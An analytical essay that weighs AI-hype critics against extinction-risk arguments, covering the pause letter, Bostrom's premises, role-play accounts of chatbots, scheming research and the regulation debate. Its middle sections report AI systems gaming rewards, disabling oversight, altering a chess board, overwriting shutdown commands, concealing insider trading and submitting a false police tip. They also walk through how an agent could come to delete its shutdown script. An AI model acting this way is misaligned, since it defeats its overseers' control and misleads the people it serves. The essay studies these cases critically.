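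*"The AI Con" Con* is much harsher. It describes the book as an account of the AI of 2020 and accuses it of contradicting itself, because AI can't be useless and also replace writers. The accusation of contradiction fails because a company can profit from worse work if it is cheap enough. Bender and Hanna say that image and text generators can't do the work adequately but do it "well enough for careers to be cut short", after which companies rehire people cheaply to repair the output. Translators have had this experience, according to Bender's encyclopedia article. As their usual work dried up, clients offered them work correcting machine translations, which pays less and isn't correspondingly easier. But the book wrongly treats this as the general case, which the results on software contradict.

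Bender has mostly answered such critics as a group. In social media posts in 2026, she wrote that "Language modeling is a useful component of many technologies", and gave the example of the speech transcription that Māori people built for their own language. She advised people who defend a particular tool to stop calling it AI, so that they needn't defend everything else sold under that name. This partly answers Raju, because it allows a critic to praise protein prediction and condemn chatbots. It doesn't address the language models that write software, which are the products the book attacks.

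Bender replied "How do you know?" to people who say that they use these tools carefully and check every output. She also asked what example they set for others. The first question is hard to answer for a diagnosis or a legal brief, and people do overrate their own vigilance, but programmers can at least partly answer it by running tests.

Some critics now call the whole position denial. The Philosophical Salon traces a "denialism" to the parrot thesis and *The AI Con*, and argues that it had some logic when the tools were still rough but has since become untenable. Bender rejected the label in a January 2026 newsletter post, "Resistance Isn't Denialism", calling it a tactic boosters use to try to erase the work of people who resist AI. Her distinction is fair, since one can refuse a tool because of who owns it, whose work went into it or what it does to a profession, while accepting that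 it works. But *The AI Con* also states that what companies are developing as AI "does not work" for an overwhelmingly large portion of the people alive today. The case for resistance doesn't depend on that claim, which late-2026 evidence has damaged more than any other part of the critique.

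## The charge against extinction warnings, and whether those warnings need a machine that understands

The claim that AI "does not work" for most people comes from the chapter of *The AI Con* on extinction warnings. Bender and Hanna use it as a reason to doubt that the industry is on its way to building the powerful machines that doomers fear. By then they had been arguing with doomers for about two years, since a campaign for a pause in AI development cited the parrots paper in a footnote.

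### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't do so quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Gary Marcus signed too, although he doubts that language models reason. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, and the institute then began to verify new ones.

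The letter began by claiming that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote to this claim lists twelve works in alphabetical order, so the parrots paper comes first and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* second. But Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had argued that people wrongly see intelligence in fluent text, and had never credited any system with human-competitive intelligence. The institute cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck's team, for its further claim that current systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks.

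The letter also described labs racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda or automate all the jobs, and whether they should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), the four people listed on the parrots paper, answered on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, and they objected to the imagined "powerful digital minds". They called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".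 Such language, they argued, makes people think there is a sentient being behind the text and treats the machine as the one acting, when the people who build it are accountable. The statement contains the shared-error claim two years before the book.

Margaret Mitchell separately criticised the letter, saying it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4 and that the institute had treated many questionable ideas as given, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

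The complaint about the footnote is fair, because the institute cited the paper for a view that its authors reject. The complaint about "minds" is also fair as a criticism of the wording. But the letter's questions about propaganda and jobs don't depend on that word, and neither do its proposals for audits, legal liability and public money for safety research. Even the question about being outsmarted and replaced is still alarming if "nonhuman minds" becomes "nonhuman systems". Whether the mistake is only in the wording depends on the argument that the letter summarizes.

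### From a magazine article to chapter six

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence statement that Altman signed. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed, including Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The statement doesn't mention minds or how extinction might come about.

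Bender and Hanna responded in August with a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that language models have "no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason", and that boosters who claim otherwise are relying on faith. They called the *Sparks* paper and OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 junk science, partly because nobody outside the company could check what was in the training data. They added that doomers cite this junk science to draw attention to "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue and destroying humanity".

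On this account, the doomers get their mistake from the boosters, because their warnings rest on exaggerated evidence of what the machines can do. That was true of the pause letter, whose footnotes cite both of the works that Bender and Hanna attack. But the charge then depends on how capable the systems really are. Someone warning of extinction in late 2026 no longer needs to rely on *Sparks*, because AI systems now produce new mathematical proofs. These are much better evidence of capability, and anyone with the expertise can check them without seeing the training data.

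Walters (2025) mentions in a review, *The ouroboros of hype*, that the sixth chapter of *The AI Con* is titled "I'm Sorry, Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That", the line the computer HAL uses to refuse an astronaut's order in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *"The AI Con" Con* quotes Bender and Hanna's summary of the doomers' scenario, in which machines become "'sentient' enough to have their own preferences and interests", which differ markedly from humanity's. The reviewer replies that doomers have said many times that a machine needn't be conscious to be dangerous, because a machine that steers the world in some direction can kill people without feeling anything.

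Bender and Hanna also reject alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, because they think it assumes that further AI development is inevitable. This objection is weak, because a government can plan for a biological attack without thinking that one must happen. It does apply to laboratories that justify building the next system by saying that somebody else will build it anyway. Bender and Hanna say that the doomers make an extraordinary claim and owe extraordinary evidence. That demand is reasonable, and it applies to each part of the doomers' argument separately.

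Bender and Hanna are slightly more careful in the first chapter than in the sixth, allowing that the machines doomers fear might kill everyone "intentionally or unintentionally". A few pages later, though, they describe the machines as "artificial minds hell-bent on turning us into paper clips". The paper clips come from Bostrom, who imagined a machine with the task of making as many as possible. That machine isn't hell-bent on hurting anybody, but it uses up everything within reach, including people, because everything contains usable material.

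The charge has changed little since. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), a podcast episode from May 2026, criticises a panel on the existential threat of AI hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, whose "descent into doomerism" is described in the programme notes.

### The extinction argument in four premises

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define it similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as predicting and steering the world. These definitions describe what a system can do, without reference to experience or meaning.

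Bostrom adds two general theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have wise or kind aims. The second, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and gaining resources, are useful for nearly every final goal.

The extinction argument then runs roughly like this:

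1. **Capability.** People will build AI systems that predict and plan much better than humans in nearly every field that matters.
2. **Wrong objectives.** Nobody can reliably give such a system exactly the objective its makers intend, so it will probably pursue something else.
3. **Resistance to correction.** Whatever it pursues, it will usually achieve more if nobody switches it off or changes its objective, so it will tend to prevent both.
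4. **Loss of control.** A system that plans much better than people will win that contest, and people will lose the power to decide their own future, perhaps by dying.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong version of this view. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. A person can accept the four premises as possibilities without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

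The table shows whether each premise requires understanding, communicative intent or goal-directed behaviour. Bender and Koller define understanding as getting from words to what somebody is trying to convey.

| Premise | Needs understanding? | Needs communicative intent? | Needs goal-directed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Possibly, for dealing with people | No | Yes, since planning is part of the definition |
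| Wrong objectives | No | No | Yes |
| Resistance to correction | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Possibly, for dealing with people | No | Yes |
| Catastrophe through human misuse (a separate argument) | No | No | No, because people supply the goal |

The critics' view of language is most likely to matter for **capability**. To take control from people, a machine would probably have to persuade, hire or mislead some of them, which would require predicting how they would take its messages. An octopus that can't help A with the bear would also be unable to outmanoeuvre a government. So if a lack of understanding permanently limits what a system can do with language, the first premise fails, and the last one fails with it.

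But this is a prediction about performance, and Bender and Koller's definitions don't establish it. The premise would hold if a system without understanding could work out which message will make an accountant transfer the money. Whether such a system can reason reliably about people, as opposed to theorems, is still open. Other reasons to doubt the premise have nothing to do with meaning. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists the views that the brain is too difficult to replicate and that superintelligence is too far away to be worth thinking about.

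A machine can pursue the wrong objective without understanding or intent. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It did not finish the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. The program had no language, and its behavior can be explained without malice.

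A common objection is that a really intelligent machine would realise what its makers meant. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes Bostrom's 2014 book on this point: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". He argues that the machine would still pursue the goal it has, and that its makers' meaning would matter to it only as a means. So this premise doesn't require a machine that understands, and understanding wouldn't provide protection. If anything, the parrot view makes the premise more likely, since a system that can't work out what people mean would have trouble doing it.

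A program can resist correction through simple arithmetic, without representing a fear of death, although this is the behavior that sounds most like the wish of a living thing. Suppose a planning program has to finish a database by morning. It estimates a 90 percent chance of success if it runs all night, and a 30 percent chance that the operator will switch it off. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If it disables the switch first, the few minutes this takes lower its chance from 0.90 to 0.88, but nobody can stop it. A program that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore disable the switch.

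Its makers could change the ranking by subtracting more than 0.25 from any plan that touches the switch. That is easy when there is one switch and they know about it, but much harder when the system finds options they never thought of. Much of the dispute among people who take the extinction argument seriously is about whether anyone can do it reliably.

The program also has to plan by ranking whole courses of action, and a chatbot that answers one question doesn't obviously do that. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares use but barely defend the premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If someone could build one that only answered questions honestly, the extinction argument would lose its third premise. Critics would do better to attack this premise than to point to the absence of a mind, but they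 mostly leave it alone.

**Loss of control** is the claim that machines would win a conflict with people. It is doubtful for practical reasons. For example, machines depend on people for electricity and chips, and other machines might help people resist. These objections apply whether a system has a rich inner life or none.

Catastrophe through misuse requires even less of the machine. If somebody uses a model to design a pathogen, the person supplies the goal, and the model only has to give correct instructions. The critics could deny that it can, but then they would have to defend the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball, which the evidence already contradicts. Bender and Hanna insist that people are accountable for what they do with automation, and that principle fits misuse very well. They discuss The Gospel, a system the Israeli military used to greatly expand its choice of targets in Gaza.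 That is far from extinction, but it shows how a system with no aims of its own can increase the scale of human violence.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned against anthropomorphism long before critics accused doomers of it. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky mocked old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. His point was that readers shouldn't assume a machine would share human motives, including malice. Bostrom's book gives the same warning about a superintelligence's abilities and motivations. These warnings show that the argument doesn't simply copy *Terminator*, but both writers could still be anthropomorphizing, since people can make a mistake they warn against, and both use words such as "goal" and "want". Yudkowsky and Soares explain that by "want"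 they mean tenacious steering towards an outcome, whatever the machine does or doesn't feel. The remaining question is whether language models steer in this way or only produce text about characters who do.

### A story with tools attached

A language model is a strange candidate for a rogue machine because its basic training only teaches it to continue text. Murray Shanahan, of DeepMind and Imperial College London, and two colleagues take this point seriously in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). They share the critics' dislike of anthropomorphism and wanted a way to describe chatbots without it.

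Shanahan and colleagues start from how a company makes a chatbot. Before the user types anything, the software puts a hidden text in front of the conversation, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues that text, and what looks like the assistant's character is the model's best continuation of a text in which such a character appears. If the conversation drifts, so does the character. In February 2023, after Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, users reported that the chatbot threatened them with blackmail or declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues' explanation is that stories about rejected lovers are common, and the conversation had started to resemble one.

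Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the lack of a fixed character with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the person regenerates that last message, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. In the same way, the model keeps a range of characters consistent with the text so far and never settles on one. The researchers conclude that the underlying system has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense", and that there is no hidden self with an agenda behind the roles.

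Doomers still have an argument even if there is nobody there to rebel, because a model can play the role of an AI that attacks people to protect itself. Its training text includes many such stories. Shanahan and colleagues write that when role play affects the world, for example through email, the difference between a system that only pretends to act for itself and one that really does "starts to look a little moot".

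Suppose a company uses a language model to look after its servers. As with other agents, software runs the model's commands and adds the results to a log. One evening, an email in the log announces that engineers will switch the assistant off at midnight and replace it. The text now looks like the beginning of a well-known kind of story. Suppose the model then gives a probability of 0.98 to ordinary maintenance as the next step and 0.02 to a command that copies the assistant's files to another machine (both numbers are invented).

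On most evenings the software draws the maintenance command. When it draws the copying command instead, which has a probability of 0.02, that command becomes part of the log, and the text is now about an assistant that has started to escape. A second step in the escape might then have a probability of 0.6, and a third, deleting the shutdown script, might have 0.8. The chance of all three is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0096, or about one evening in a hundred. If ten thousand companies received such an email, about 96 would lose their shutdown script.

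Nothing in this example understands the email or means anything by its commands. The model also had no goal fixed beforehand, since with a different random draw it would have gone on cleaning up files. The script is gone all the same, so a critic who takes the example as proof that the machine is "only" continuing a story is right about what caused the damage, but that doesn't make the damage any smaller.

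The example doesn't extend to extinction, though, because a model using real tools can't make an attack succeed just by writing that it did, as a novelist can. A command to lower a defence may return an error, and the model can then continue only if it produces something that works. To do serious damage, it would have to get past many such obstacles. A model that did so consistently would be adjusting its actions to reach an outcome as circumstances changed, and its behaviour would be goal-directed whether or not anybody calls it role play.

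Shanahan and colleagues deliberately discuss the model before further training, so their account covers only part of what companies sell now. Today's agents are also trained with rewards for finishing tasks, which favours behaviour that gets past obstacles. The habit of continuing stories and the habit of completing tasks can each make an agent persist, and the second can do so without a story about a disobedient machine.

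### "Goal" and "deceive"

The critics' best answer is that calling these systems goal-directed already concedes too much. If "goal-directed" only means that behaviour tends towards an outcome, then a stone rolling into a valley has the goal of reaching the bottom. People readily attribute goals to things, as viewers of Heider and Simmel's moving triangles did. On KQED Bender described a habit of reporting events "as if the computer systems themselves did it of their own volition", which leaves out the people who built and used them. On this view, "the model deceived its manager" is a projection, and the accurate description is that researchers wrote a scene with a manager in it, ran a text generator, and got a false sentence.

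This is right about many headlines. But "deceive" can also describe something without a mind. Some orchids look and smell so much like a female wasp that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. Biologists call this deception, though the orchid intends nothing, because the resemblance exists for its effect on the wasp. For a language model, the corresponding question would be whether it produces false statements mainly when a true one would block the outcome it has been steering towards. Researchers can test this by varying the situation and counting the false statements. A stone rolling downhill would fail the equivalent test for having goals, since it stops in the first ditch.

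The critics' other complaint, that researchers may write the scene so that the dangerous output is the obvious continuation, is therefore more damaging. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2024), Bender mocked tests for "dangerous capabilities" in Google's Gemini model, introducing them as the work of "doomers to deflate". A much more patient version of the complaint came a year later from within a government body that studies these risks.

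### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers don't want.

Those attempts began hopefully. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe in a trailer, with clothes and toys, and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase made from words she already knew. Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned over 1,000 signs, and in 1978 Patterson announced that language was no longer exclusive to humans. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and hoped to take him to Africa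 one day as an interpreter.

Terrace then recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and found from the videos that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do sums by stamping a hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs and began "Give orange me give eat orange". It had no syntax, and Nim seemed to have kept signing until he got the orange. The funding disappeared after Terrace published these results.

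Summerfield and colleagues blame excitement about an astonishing hypothesis, researchers who badly wanted it to be true (Patterson called herself Koko's mother), reliance on anecdotes without controls, and the lack of a theory that could separate language from duller explanations. They see the same weaknesses in the research on scheming. Some of their examples make it easy to see why:

- In one study, the instructions told a model to give wrong answers to questions whose correct answers might provide dangerous information. It did, and the researchers called this strategic underperformance.
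- In another, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it "Nothing else matters". It then found out that its developers had a different goal, and that it could get its way by disabling an oversight mechanism. It sometimes did so.
- Models playing chess against the strong program Stockfish sometimes altered the board to win, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play.

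All of these prompts resemble a trainer's cue. The mundane explanation is that the model continued the scene as the prompt suggested. To rule that out, researchers need to run the same scene without the suggestion. Summerfield and colleagues ask for such controls, for explicit theories and for less talk of what models "know" or "want".

They also warn against assuming that a model's written reasoning shows how it actually reached its decision. In one experiment, a model under pressure to make money traded on an insider tip, then wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit this to its manager. In another, researchers slipped hints about the right answer into test questions, and models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. If written reasoning leaves out what changed the answer, a sentence in it that reads like a confession is weak evidence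 about what caused the behaviour.

Bender might have written much of this, but the paper does not support her premise. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI has mastered natural language, which apes never did. They say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously, and they give three reasons why scheming is possible in theory. Vague rewards often produce unwanted behaviour. The training text is full of human schemes for getting money and power, which a model could copy. Agents already set themselves intermediate tasks that nobody asked for, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem.

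The comparison with apes also has a limit. Terrace wanted to know whether Nim had language, and cues from the trainer invalidated the evidence for it. A safety researcher may only want to know whether a system will disable oversight when the text around it points that way. The system could do so without understanding, just as Clever Hans tapped his hoof without knowing arithmetic. Some users will surely write prompts such as "achieve this at all costs", so a cued result is still evidence of how the system could behave in use. But it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs without a cue. Summerfield and colleagues draw this distinction between capability and propensity.

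The result of one experiment they review is harder to attribute to the prompt. Researchers gave models maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. These models had been trained heavily to finish problems, and shutting down would have prevented that, so they may have acted from a learned tendency to complete the task rather than a wish to survive. That explanation is very close to the example of the program with the database, and such a tendency is all that the third premise requires.

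### Real websites

Incidents outside staged scenarios are better evidence of how a model tends to behave, and Anthropic has published some. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

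Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026) report that in July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have misled nobody. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

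These incidents only partly answer the charge of staging. Anthropic hadn't set out to produce them, and the websites and the police were real. But some happened during evaluations, which are artificial, and a model may respond to a real site as it would to the imitation sites used in many tests. That would be role play with real consequences, as Shanahan and colleagues described it. The account also comes from Anthropic, which makes the model and has an interest in how people see it.

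Working around a restriction is goal-directed behaviour in the plain sense, because Claude kept working towards the same result after circumstances changed. The simplest explanation is that it was still pursuing the task people had given it, so the behaviour isn't evidence that it had an objective of its own. Any loss of control was brief, as Anthropic could cut off the internet access. The incidents therefore support a modest form of the second and third premises, in which a system pursues its task in ways its makers didn't intend and doesn't stop where they wanted it to. They provide no evidence for the fourth premise and little evidence about how a much more capable system would behave.

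The false tip fits the critics' description better than the doomers'. A form for murder tips calls for text that looks like a tip, and the model produced one without having information about any murder. The case also fits the critics' view of accountability, because the police could complain to a company, and did.

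## The charge that warnings of doom help sell AI and hide present harms

The critics argue that companies publish alarming claims about their own products to make them seem powerful and to draw attention away from present harms. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because its capabilities had increased so much. That spring Bender told the BBC that such alarms were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". According to a University of Washington notice, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she added that the companies direct people's worries towards a machine that might destroy humanity and away from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

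Bender claimed that warnings of doom advertise how powerful AI is and distract people from the harm it does now. Critics often add that the warnings bring AI companies the kind of regulation they want. People usually treat these claims as one, but each could be true without the others. A warning might impress investors without changing any law, or draw news coverage away from pollution without making anyone money.

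### Fear as advertising

The idea that warnings about a technology can help sell it is older than ChatGPT. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the term "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that accepts the sellers' claims about a technology but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with Meta, whose head tells investors that its technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls minds repeats that pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the term to AI, and Vinsel has interviewed Bender about AI hype on his podcast.

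Vinsel was describing critics who help sellers by accident, whereas AI companies are accused of giving the warnings themselves. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, traces the practice to IBM in the 1970s. Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer who had started a rival firm, complained that IBM's sales staff instilled "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" in customers considering his machines. Kherroubi Garcia sees the same strategy in OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in February 2019 and in Anthropic's decision about Mythos.

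But IBM was casting doubt on somebody else's computers, which doesn't explain why a company would frighten people about its own product. Kherroubi Garcia's explanation is that the warning presents the company as the only one fit to handle something so dangerous. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that a frightened public also marvels at what the machine can do. Its example is a story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the document describing the model's training and failures. The card left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the model's behaviour, so the model seemed to act more independently than it had. Quanta calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy".

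The omission is a real fault, and Summerfield and colleagues found the same one in research on scheming. Whether the claims of power are "unsubstantiated" depends on the case. GPT-2 supports the critics, since it couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and OpenAI released the whole model without any disaster nine months after calling it too risky to release. The evidence for the newer claims is better. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Cryptographers can check such an attack themselves, whatever Anthropic hopes to gain from announcing it.

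Even a true warning can help sell AI, though, so it also matters whether warnings attract money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that there is no evidence that they do. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, since it excited investors and alarmed other people.

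Anthropic's growth could be used to support either side. In August 2026 its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, and its chief executive, Amodei, warns about AI more than most of his rivals do. But Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools. A company can try a coding tool before paying for it, so it has less reason than an investor to rely on frightening warnings. A better test would show investors or buyers the same product with and without the warning and compare their offers.

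There is some evidence that warnings of doom make AI look at least slightly more powerful. In survey experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The ratings don't show whether this would lead anyone to buy it.

Some investors think the warnings hurt business. Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei was making business difficult for AI companies by feeding the public's dislike of AI, which has strengthened opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that the companies hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the laboratories as in "full panic" about public opinion, and Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to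 AI execs*, reports that AI's leaders have become a political liability in Washington. Warnings could still impress a bank while frightening voters, but it would be odd to advertise AI with warnings that have left much of the public disliking it.

### Rules that suit the companies

People rarely distinguish two versions of the claim about regulation. One is that companies warn of distant dangers to avoid binding rules, and the other is that they do so to obtain binding rules that only they can afford to follow. Either strategy would serve the companies, but in any particular case evidence for one tends to count against the other.

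Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, argues for the avoidance version of the charge in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. The article begins in December 1953 at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives met to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to call for more research. Tobacco companies cast doubt on a present harm, and even the nuclear industry played down the risk of catastrophe, whereas AI executives emphasise a future danger. Kayser-Bril thinks the aim is the same, because the future danger makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to manage the technology.

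Kayser-Bril's main evidence is from Brussels. European Commission documents from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. The sequence suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening, and governments had other reasons to protect their own AI companies. Fear of future systems also led to some regulation, since the Act adopted in 2024 still put extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

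An American case fits Kayser-Bril's account better. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. OpenAI had opposed the bill, although Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before. Someone who warns in general terms and then resists a specific rule can be accused of using the warning to replace the rule.

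In November 2026 Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the coded message is that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine, and that anyone else will bring the apocalypse. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had already been "amping up this rhetoric" with stock-market flotations approaching and defence contracts in view, and were now using the rhetoric as an excuse not to float. Either claim could be true of a company at a given time, but if the same motive explains both floating and not floating, neither outcome is evidence for it.

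The second version of the claim, that companies want expensive rules, is called regulatory capture. Its best-known advocate in this dispute is David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump who does not share Gebru's politics. Several events in 2026 tested this version of the claim.

An executive order on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which companies could give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 10 June Amodei called for more, including mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.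 Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at that scale, so it had to shut the models down everywhere, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI into limiting the release of its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the block as the compulsory approval scheme that the executive order had said it wasn't creating, with even less process. The block was temporary, but it came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the company had hoped its warnings would win it comfortable treatment, they didn't. That doesn't refute the capture claim, which is about the rules companies ask for, because Anthropic hadn't asked for the block. After a month like that, a fixed licensing procedure would look attractive to any company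 that needed to tell investors when its next product could go on sale.

On 30 November, Amodei set out the rules he did want. According to VandeHei and Allen, they include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", arguing that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small makers of custom models can't.

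To illustrate his objection, suppose compliance costs every company $100 million a year. Anthropic, with $65 billion in revenue, would spend about 0.15 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $200 million would spend half. Amodei answered this objection in August, telling Baker and Sacks that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Such an exemption would eliminate the start-up's compliance cost, so whether a bill amounts to regulatory capture depends mostly on where its thresholds are set.

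The waiting period is harder to judge. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The rule would preserve that lead if it delayed every leading laboratory equally, but would let the others catch up if it covered only the leader's models.

Capture is most plausible in the case of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two rivals have both warned policymakers about such models, which are free to download and compete directly with the closed models the companies sell access to. Their argument may still be right. People can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model, and safety advocates with nothing to sell have long worried about this. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models. But when a company's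 safety argument matches its commercial interest this closely, lawmakers should seek evidence from independent sources.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks prefers to discipline the companies through product liability, which would make them pay for harm after it happens. Liability works less well when a catastrophe leaves no solvent company to sue, and it doesn't work at all for extinction. Kahn replies to Sacks that food safety rules probably favour restaurant chains a little, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that regulation needn't destroy competition, although opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading model.

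The companies also have quieter ways to influence the law. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026, *Generative Influence*). Lobbyists can ask for a favourable clause without frightening anyone, but public warnings are harder to control. After a researcher left Anthropic in 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", members of Congress called for new regulation. Axios describes the industry's worst case as losing "full control of the politics" of AI, with both parties rushing to slow it.

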